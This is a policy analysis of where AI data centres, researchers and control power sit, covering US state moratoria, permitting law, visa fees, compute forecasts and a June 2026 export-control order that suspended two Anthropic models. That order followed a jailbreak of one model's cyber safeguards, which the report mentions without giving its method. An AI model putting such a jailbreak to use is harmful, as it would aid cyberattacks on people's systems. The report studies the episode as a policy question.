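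New York became the first state to stop new data centre projects statewide. Its legislature had passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order on 14 July 2026, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026). The order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centres unless it had already judged the application complete.

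New York's pause on new hyperscale projects lasts up to a year, while officials study how data centres affect energy, water and air. It ends when they finish writing common standards, and projects that meet those standards can then go ahead. Governor Hochul also wants to repeal the sales tax exemption for very large data centres and may require developers to pay into a fund for the grid, according to her announcement, WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) estimates that the order halted about $10 billion of development.

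Data centres were a major issue in the November midterm elections. Voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict them, including at least 17 total bans. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states, including Georgia, Texas and New Mexico, had campaigned on pausing development or adding restrictions.

The promised restrictions vary widely. In Ohio, Amy Acton won the governorship with a plan to make data centres cover all their own costs, employ union labour and build only on previously developed land. A company with enough money could meet those terms, and companies have begun offering concessions. Amazon, for example, has stopped circulating non-disclosure agreements about planned projects.

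### The federal permitting law

Congress was meanwhile trying to speed up construction. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 to 33 on 19 November, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December. President Trump signed it two days later. In the House, 46 Democrats voted for it and 165 against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Democratic House leaders objected that it gutted environmental law and removed court review.

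The permitting law gives federal agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years for the longer environmental impact statement. Recent impact statements took 4.2 years on average and ran to about 1,700 pages, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). The law also shortens the deadline for some lawsuits. Agencies have 180 days to change their procedures, so developers will not see the full effect until well into 2027.

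Large computing sites must also pay the transmission costs that utilities assign to them. The consulting firm Grid Strategies estimates that data centres could pay $55 billion this way, $35 billion more than under current policy (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026, *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*). Kircher and Cha (2026), in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, object that the protection covers only electricity, so households could still pay more for gas if utilities extend pipelines to data centres and spread the cost over all their customers. Kircher and Cha also argue that the law removes chances for residents to influence where data centres go.

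However, residents keep their strongest power. Liu and colleagues explain that most data centres stand on private land, so developers need state and local approval rather than federal approval. The law weakens states' ability to challenge projects over water quality or to delay some interstate power lines. It should help ModelCo get a transmission line sooner, but a county can still refuse to let ModelCo build a data centre at the end of it.

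### Another state or another country

If New York turns ModelCo away, the company can apply in another state. Dacombe (2026), in *America's AI backlash won't help Britain*, thinks the backlash is very unlikely to make Britain a more competitive place to build. New York is the only state with a statewide ban, many others still offer tax incentives, and American sites remain quick to build and power. Dacombe puts the chance that all 50 states become less competitive than Britain at "close to zero".

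This argument is convincing about Britain, which has its own shortage of power. But a developer might go abroad long before all 50 states became unattractive, because only some of them have a large site with power available soon. If Texas, Georgia and several others adopted strict limits at the same time, the remaining states might not have room for everyone. A developer that moves to a new state may also have to join the back of another queue for a grid connection.

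The limited supply of chips gives companies another reason to consider sites abroad. Europe 2031 assumes that factories are already making AI chips at close to full capacity, regardless of where the chips are installed. A company whose American site has no power would be paying for idle chips, and might send them to Norway or Malaysia if a building there were ready. But foreign sites need the same scarce turbines and transformers, and the US government can discourage the move. On 20 November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad.

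So far the evidence supports Dacombe's view. New York's pause is temporary, and the $10 billion of projects it halted is small compared with the industry's spending. The new governors' promises could matter more, but most have not yet become law. The most likely effects by 2030 are delays and a shift in construction towards friendlier states. That shift would change which state has authority over a data centre's site, but federal law would still apply.

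### Forecasts of regional shares

Forecasts that give other countries a larger share rely mainly on those countries' own building plans. Europe 2031 gives two projections of AI data centre capacity in 2031, measured in gigawatts. The default assumes that Europe keeps its current level of ambition and completes most of its announced projects. The alternative assumes that European governments set out in 2026 to triple their share.

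| Region | Default, share of gigawatts in 2031 | Ambitious Europe, share of gigawatts in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | About 60% |
| China | 15% | About 13.5% |
| Europe | Slightly above 5% | 15% |
| All other countries | 11% | Slightly under 11% |

The difference between the two projections comes almost entirely from European policy. Because chip supply limits the world total, Europe 2031 assumes that extra chips for Europe would otherwise have gone mostly to the United States. Europe would also need sites that can get power quickly, such as old industrial areas in Germany and Poland that already have very large grid connections. Most of the additional capacity would not open until 2030 or 2031, so a delay of a year or two would push much of it beyond the forecast period.

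These shares understate the American share of computing capacity because Chinese chips do less work per watt. If the efficiency gap stays the same, the United States would have about 76% of computing capacity in the default projection and about 65% in the alternative. Epoch AI estimates the current American share at 72%, so it could rise or fall.

The world total is less certain than the table suggests. Europe 2031 expects about 370 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2031, which would use about 2,600 TWh a year at 80% load. The IEA expects all data centres, including those that don't run AI, to use only 950 TWh in 2030, and BloombergNEF forecasts less than 2,400 TWh for all data centres even in 2035. If the world built only half of the 370 gigawatts and Europe still completed the 21 gigawatts in the default projection, Europe's share would be about 11% with no change in policy. But shortages severe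 enough to halve the world total would probably delay European projects too.

The 11% share for all other countries also depends on plans that nobody has announced. That share would be about 41 gigawatts, but the gigawatt-scale projects that Europe 2031 lists in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total only about 24 gigawatts.

European governments would gain the most authority as hosts if the ambitious projection came true. They would host about 56 gigawatts of AI data centres, compared with 21 in the default projection. In the default, France has 37% of Europe's capacity, while Germany and Norway, which is outside the EU, have 9% each. The United States would still host most of the world's AI compute in either projection. It has roughly 257 gigawatts in the default, and about 71 of them would have to go abroad to bring its share below half. That is more than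 all countries except the United States and China would have combined.

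## Where the researchers are and where they are moving

Researchers can move much faster than data centres, so a government that wants its own frontier developer might start by recruiting people. It is hard to say how many it would need, because most studies of AI researchers count people named on papers and patents, and frontier developers publish little about how they build their models.

### Developers and their offices abroad

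Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers 95 notable AI models from 2025, which Epoch AI selected for their technical advances, historical importance or citations. American institutions helped make 50 of them, Chinese institutions 30, South Korean institutions five and European institutions two. Companies made 87 of the 95 without a university partner, and universities made only one on their own.

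A few developers account for most of these models. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Anthropic seven, xAI five and Meta three. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot released 11, four and three. The French developer Mistral is not among the 20 organisations in the Index's chart.

These totals show which country's institutions make models, but not where the staff work. The Index assigns a model to a country if at least one author belongs to an institution based there. Its totals for organisations count Google DeepMind's work under Google. Research in an American company's foreign office may therefore count only as American.

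Anthropic is expanding quickly outside the United States. In May 2026 it opened an office in Milan, its sixth in Europe after Dublin, London, Munich, Paris and Zurich (Pollina, 2026, *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office*). It had about 200 staff in London at the time and was planning a new office there for 800. It also planned to triple its workforce outside the United States.

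A new office does not necessarily do research. Anthropic's Milan staff would start by doing sales, marketing and technical support for Italian customers such as the insurer Generali, and some policy work. They may know little more than the customers do about how the company trains its models. The London totals do not separate researchers from other staff, so they don't show how much of its research Anthropic does in Britain.

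### Researchers are more spread out than chips

The AI Index also estimates how many AI "authors and inventors" work in each country. Its figures come from Zeki Data, a company that identifies people through their research papers, datasets and models. Zeki does not cover China.

The table compares nine countries. Its migration figures show the gain or loss over a year, calculated by multiplying the Index's 12-month average of monthly figures by 12.

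| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Arrivals minus departures, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +312 | 50 |
| India | 50,460 | −203 | None listed |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 | None listed |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 | 1 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 | 1 |
| France | 18,820 | +1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −21 | 5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +37 | None listed |
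| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +31 | None listed |

The ten European countries in the Index's data have about 165,000 of these people, three-quarters as many as the United States. Yet Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI compute, compared with 72% for the United States. A general lack of AI researchers is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Europe makes so few leading models.

India has more than eight times as many AI authors and inventors as South Korea but no model on the list, while South Korea has five. One reason is that Zeki's definition is broad. Healthcare, image processing and software engineering are among the most common specialisms, and someone who builds software to read X-rays may never have trained a large language model. Coverage may also be uneven, since Japan has fewer AI authors and inventors than Singapore in the data.

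### Fewer newcomers to the United States

The United States still attracts more AI researchers than it loses, but its annual net gain fell 92%, from a peak of about 3,900 in 2022 to 312 in 2025.

The Index describes an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of researchers and developers moving to the United States, but its chart shows arrivals minus departures. That number can fall because fewer people come or because more people leave. If more are leaving, a country hoping to recruit may be able to hire experienced staff from American developers. If fewer are arriving, other countries may be keeping more of their own graduates.

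Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) describes Zeki's own report, which covered about 800,000 people in 115 countries and found that American arrivals and departures had roughly balanced. Zeki attributed the decline to cuts to federal science funding, less hiring by large companies and other countries' efforts to build their own AI industries. But in Zeki's data the decline starts in late 2022, before the funding cuts of 2025 and the visa fee introduced later that year, so those policies may have worsened it but cannot have started it. The report doesn't independently confirm the Index, because both use Zeki's data.

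America still had the largest net gain in the data. Britain had the next largest, at 62 people in a year. India had the largest net loss in 2025, although Zeki had expected it to start gaining people. Even if America's net gain fell to zero, it would keep its 220,000 people, and it would take years of large losses to change its position much.

### Chinese researchers in the United States

China's absence matters a great deal here, because so many leading AI researchers come from there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up a sample from the Paulson Institute's Global AI Talent Tracker, also known as the MacroPolo tracker. The original sample had 675 researchers of all nationalities who had papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most prestigious in AI. Exactly 100 of them had taken their first degrees in China and were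 working or studying at American institutions.

Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Historically, around 90% of Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States have stayed long term, so the result suggests little change. But the sample is small, and if the 100 were drawn at random from a larger group of similar researchers, the share of that group who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%.

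Many Chinese researchers in the United States had reasons to leave. From 2018, American restrictions and proposed bans left Chinese students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. US prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in prominent cases, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Meanwhile, Chinese companies had begun to offer frontier AI work, which was rare in China five or ten years earlier.

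The ten who returned to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups now use its Kimi models.

Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about researchers who never go to America. According to the original tracker, Chinese institutions' share of NeurIPS authors rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. The share of authors with first degrees from China rose from 29% to nearly half, and more of them were choosing to stay there. The 2022 figures are four years old, and the gap between the two countries may have changed a lot since.

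### The people who built DeepSeek's models

The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of 356 researchers credited as authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers, the latest from April 2026. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

That majority is uncertain because the histories of 85 authors are unknown. People with purely Chinese careers would make up 41% of the total if all 85 had worked or studied abroad, and 65% if none had. Either way, DeepSeek recruited well over a hundred people with no recorded affiliation outside China.

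Another 80 authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them are now in China. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China. Those who had spent five years or more in the United States were no more likely to stay than those who had been there briefly, though only 13 had spent that long there.

This return rate looks very different from the 10% that Sheehan and Zhuang found. But the Hoover researchers started with people who had written a Chinese company's papers, so they were likely to find people who had returned. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America, which makes their sample much better for estimating how many leave.

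Both results can be true because one company needs few people. If one in ten of 1,000 Chinese researchers in America went home, China would gain 100 people, more than the 80 DeepSeek authors who have ever had an American affiliation. The United States can therefore keep nearly all its Chinese researchers and still train a substantial part of a competitor's staff.

### What conference papers miss

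NeurIPS authors are a poor substitute for a list of frontier developers' staff, because the conference accepts work from universities, while companies make nearly all notable models. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in America, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs. The other 41 worked for companies, including Apple and Tesla as well as frontier developers.

Developers also keep much of their work secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how large several of their most demanding models are, how much data was used to train them or how long the training took. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. An engineer who works out why a training run on 100,000 chips keeps crashing has very valuable knowledge, but may never write a paper about it.

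A country's rank in AI can depend on whether we count papers or models. China leads in AI publications and citations, and its number of papers among the 100 most cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. The United States made 50 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 30.

The Hoover study is more useful for this purpose because DeepSeek names so many contributors on its papers. The study probably misses people who keep the computers running or prepare data, and a similar study of a more secretive company would miss far more. None of these studies counts the staff of all the frontier developers by country, so any estimate of how many work outside their employer's home country would be mostly guesswork.

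### The $100,000 visa fee

American technology companies hire many foreign staff on H-1B visas, which let skilled people work in the United States for a few years. Congress created the visa in 1990, and most private employers compete for 85,000 new places a year through a lottery. In September 2025 President Trump's proclamation *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) added a $100,000 payment for certain new visas. Employers had previously paid between $2,000 and $5,000.

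Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is lawful. A federal court in Washington upheld it against a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, but on 8 June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down, ruling that it was a tax Congress had never authorised. A third case was pending in California, and according to Fortune (2026), the dispute might reach the Supreme Court.

An appeals court in Boston refused in July to suspend the Massachusetts ruling, Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. In September Trump extended the fee anyway, to 21 September 2027, according to *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The government still could not collect it then, while the appeals continued.

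The fee had a large exemption even before the courts blocked it. Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) explains that the fee did not apply to renewals or to foreigners already in the United States on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs. ModelCo would have paid nothing extra to hire a Chinese graduate of Stanford, but $100,000 to bring the same person from Beijing. American Bazaar reports that a government lawyer told a court in Oakland that only about 70 employers had paid the fee by February 2026.

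Employers submitted 211,600 registrations for the visas in the first lottery after the fee, down 38.5% from 343,981 the year before, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. The share of successful candidates with advanced degrees from American universities rose from 57% to 71.5%.

That year the government also began to weight the lottery in favour of senior, highly paid workers (Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says*, 2026). The fee and the weighting would both discourage companies that hire large numbers of cheaper staff, and registrations by big IT outsourcing firms reportedly fell by 92% (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year*, 2026). These totals don't show how much of the fall came from the fee.

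Employers still filled all 85,000 places. The Center for Immigration Studies' *$100K H-1B Entry Fee Did Not Reduce H-1B Visas* argues that the fee reduced lottery entries but not visas. If 54% of the previous year's candidates were already in the country, more than 180,000 people were exempt from the fee, over twice the number of places. The Center favours lower immigration, but its explanation fits the rise in candidates with American degrees. The fee's main effect was probably to replace some recruits from abroad with foreigners who had already studied in the United States.

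A newer proposal would remove the advantage of hiring from American universities. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (August 2026) proposes a separate fee of $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual limit. The department calculated this by dividing $8.78 billion of immigration costs by 85,000 petitions. ModelCo would have to pay for the Stanford graduate too, while universities would be exempt because they are outside the limit. The proposal rests on a different law from Trump's fee, so the Massachusetts ruling does not settle whether it is valid. If both fees applied to the same recruit, the employer would owe more than $200,000.

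The US government was also considering a $100,000 fee for Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work after they graduate, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026). The fee would make it more expensive to keep foreign graduates in the country while they wait for a longer-term visa.

A frontier developer could easily afford any of these fees. Paying $103,265 for each of 356 people, the number of DeepSeek's authors, would cost about $37 million, which is less than one day of Anthropic's Colossus lease at its maximum price. A young company with little money would find the fees much harder to pay. Even rich developers can't be sure of getting a visa for a researcher, since there were still about two and a half registrations for every visa, although the new weighting improves the chances of well-paid researchers.

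Visa problems can also lead companies to move jobs abroad. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the large users of H-1B visas that have taken steps to expand in India. That would put more of Google's staff under Indian authority, but the company would still be American.

### What a researcher can take abroad

A researcher who leaves a frontier developer takes knowledge of which methods worked and which failed. Knowledge of the failures can be especially valuable, because each one may have taken the developer weeks of computing time to discover, and companies have little reason to publish them. The researcher keeps this knowledge, though contracts and trade secret law may limit what they can tell a new employer.

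A researcher who leaves a developer can't lawfully take the model weights, and a stolen copy would become outdated as the developer released better models. A researcher with enough know-how could help build the next model, but would need chips to train it on, and the old employer's chips stay in its data centres. Even researchers who stay can lose access to their developer's models because of their nationality, as Anthropic's foreign staff did for part of June 2026.

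If a researcher leaves ModelCo for a company in Paris, the French government gains authority over that person's work, but the American government keeps the same authority over ModelCo.

### How many people a new frontier developer would need

Only 31 people appear as authors on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers, and the Hoover researchers treat them as its key team. Ten of them have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, so at most 21 had experience abroad. If DeepSeek is a rough guide, a country with plenty of capable engineers might need only a few dozen experienced researchers from elsewhere, and could hire the other few hundred people at home.

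This is probably a low estimate. DeepSeek's 356 authors do not include everyone who made its models possible, and DeepSeek could recruit in a country with several other strong AI companies. A new developer somewhere else would have fewer experienced people to hire locally and would be competing with companies that keep improving their models while it gets started.

Britain, Germany and France have enough AI researchers to staff a company the size of DeepSeek many times over. Anthropic's planned London office would have more than twice as many people as DeepSeek has authors. If a few dozen senior researchers left that office to found a British company, hiring the rest of the staff would probably not be their hardest problem.

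The founders would have far more trouble getting chips. Europe's share of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 is about 1 million H100-equivalents. A developer the size of xAI would need about two-thirds of that, and one the size of OpenAI would need more than all of it. The founders would also need a lot of money. Moonshot made some of the best open models with a billion dollars, but Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026.

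The United Arab Emirates is planning a campus in Abu Dhabi that could hold far more chips than Europe has now, but the country has only about 3,000 AI authors and inventors. At its 2025 rate of net migration, it would take more than 11 years to add another 356, a 12% increase. A determined government could recruit much faster, but the campus would still depend on chips that American companies design and that the US government can stop them from exporting.

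Britain or France is therefore the most likely place outside the United States and China for migrating researchers to found a frontier developer. The company would probably have to rent much of its compute abroad, and much of the compute available to rent is in the United States. If its head office were in London and the chips it rented were in Tennessee, Britain could regulate how it was run and question its researchers, but the US government could order its American compute provider to cut off its access.

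## How the United States controls models and chips through export law

American export law covers the chips that nearly every AI developer depends on, including chips made in Taiwan. The US government also used it as the basis for its June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

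### Licences, letters and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018, lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled items and forbid anyone to export them without a licence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations. Most federal agencies must ask for public comment before they make a rule, but BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that export rules can take effect without it.

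The regulations apply to goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. If ModelCo sends controlled servers to Norway, it may need one licence to ship them there, another to send them on to Malaysia and a third to transfer them to a new user in Oslo.

The deemed-export rule treats the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. If the government put export controls on ModelCo's weights, letting an Indian engineer on a work visa open the file in San Francisco would count as exporting it to India.

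Most controls are in the published regulations, but BIS can also privately notify a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain transactions, starting immediately. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to the law site Just Security. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS can send a letter without their approval.

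### Chips that never enter the United States

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. It covers Nvidia's chips even if TSMC ships them from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia and they never enter the United States. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* gives the example of foreign chipmakers needing a BIS licence before delivering chips to certain blacklisted Chinese companies. A separate test covers foreign products that contain more than a small share of controlled American parts.

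This broad claim of authority over foreign companies resembles the one European governments resisted in the 1982 pipeline dispute. It works better for chips because chip factories need American equipment and customers. TSMC would lose far more by defying BIS than by turning away a Chinese buyer.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president separate powers. After declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can block payments and dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury uses this law for most economic sanctions. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so a president could probably bar ModelCo from serving customers in a sanctioned country, or freeze ModelCo shares owned by a sanctioned foreigner.

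IEEPA has an exception for "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that a model and its answers arguably qualify. If a court agreed, the president would have trouble using IEEPA to stop foreigners from reading what a chatbot writes.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

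Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted partners to use in defending their own systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and rents computing power to it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to US officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House cyber director Sean Cairncross then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials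 asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

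Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Commerce twelve questions about its evidence and legal authority. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June.

On 26 June, Commerce partly relented in a second letter, which let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable remained unavailable. Commerce also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of a new model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

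A third letter lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic promised to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

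According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company would give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and would assign staff and computing power to help with the testing. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

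Some of this was already happening. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and officials had helped test Fable before its release. But from then on, Anthropic was cooperating with a department that had shown it could shut down its best products. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce and notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The threat of another shutdown could have put investors off.

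### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much Amazon's technique would help an attacker. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon usable. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not because of a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said the evaluation came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce.

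In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow, that it had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that the government had provided no written evidence. No developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a government that withdrew a model over every jailbreak would stop nearly all releases.

Anthropic later gave the same task to other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5.

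Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others can easily repeat the test with the same software. If the result is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable did little to protect anyone from this technique, because attackers could have used the other models. The government may have feared that a similar jailbreak would unlock more of Fable's abilities. That is a better argument for the order, but officials have not published evidence for it.

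The decision looked worse because Anthropic was already in conflict with the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk", and the two were in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This doesn't prove that Commerce was retaliating, but outsiders couldn't rule it out because the letter came with no published standards.

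### Is using a model through the cloud an export?

If ModelCo copies its weights from the United States to a server in Norway, it exports them in the ordinary sense. But if a customer in France queries the model on a server in Tennessee, the weights stay in Tennessee and only text crosses the Atlantic. Nearly all of Fable's foreign users had this kind of remote access.

Commerce had long treated this kind of remote use as a service, outside export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which found that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests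 that BIS did not already have that authority.

The deemed-export rule has a similar problem because it applies only when someone "releases" technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. A Chinese company that asks Fable millions of questions may gain some of its abilities without seeing the weights, and Anthropic itself has warned about this. However, the Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code. Distillation should not make every chatbot conversation a controlled release if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code one.

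Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers another theory, under which an answer that explains how to build a cyber weapon may itself be controlled "technology" because it is information needed to develop a controlled item. Commerce could then require a licence for that answer. To justify blocking every answer, including harmless ones, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework "plausible" on its face but doubts that remote use alone is an export.

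The case for control is much stronger for staff who handle the weights, because they receive the technology itself. Commerce still had to explain why the weights were a controlled item. A January 2025 rule had put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration had declined to enforce it, and Commerce did not rely on it.

Anthropic might have had another defence, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. This defence seems weaker than it first appears, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable but nobody outside the company had a copy. If Anthropic argued that use counts as distribution, it would also help Commerce argue that use is an export.

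### Can a letter to one company do this?

The form of the order is easier to defend than its scope. ECRA allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and its example of such a control is informing a person that they need a licence. A letter is also fast, and months of public consultation would defeat the purpose if a model really could help attackers break into power grids.

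But Commerce's earlier letters had mostly concerned particular customers or countries, while this order covered every foreigner in the world. The regulation Commerce cited deals with military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence worldwide for that reason.

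In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed ECRA's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other departments and public notice. Kessler later told Congress that the is-informed letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Is-informed letters generally do not need such a review, but that does not settle whether Commerce could use the emerging-technology power without following the identification process.

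### What a court could review

The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A court can still decide whether Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Judges would probably be reluctant to second-guess officials about how dangerous a jailbreak is, but they routinely decide questions of law, such as what "export" means.

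Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, so the court never ruled on the argument.

The government can often avoid a ruling in this way. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal over the State Department's refusal to grant a company arms-export licences, because the department had ended its policy of refusing them while the case was under way. Courts sometimes continue with a case if the government could easily repeat what it did, and Commerce has expressly reserved the right to do so here. But a customer that has its model back has little reason to keep paying for a lawsuit.

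### A worldwide shutdown without a new law

The Commerce Department cut off users in every country within hours, using a 2018 statute and a letter with one signature. It did not need a vote in Congress, a court order or any other government's agreement. It also did not have to seize anything, because Anthropic had its headquarters, executives and most of its business in the United States and complied the same evening.

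The only reason the shutdown affected Americans was that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to identify their foreign users. If developers build reliable nationality checks, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, and fewer angry American customers would press the government to lift it.

This power works only on models that a company keeps on its own servers. Anyone can download Kimi's weights, so no government can switch off the copies. An American developer that had published its weights could not recall them either.

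### Europe's reaction

The shutdown alarmed politicians across Europe. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Britain. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

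The European Commission had already proposed a package of laws on 3 June to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology. One aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. More data centres would not have kept Fable running, because the order applied to the model wherever its servers were. Europe would have needed a comparable model of its own, and the models from Mistral, its leading developer, were well behind.

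Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the Commerce Department didn't single out any ally and American users lost access too. But a European hospital that relies on an American model is just as exposed to a shutdown that isn't aimed at Europe.

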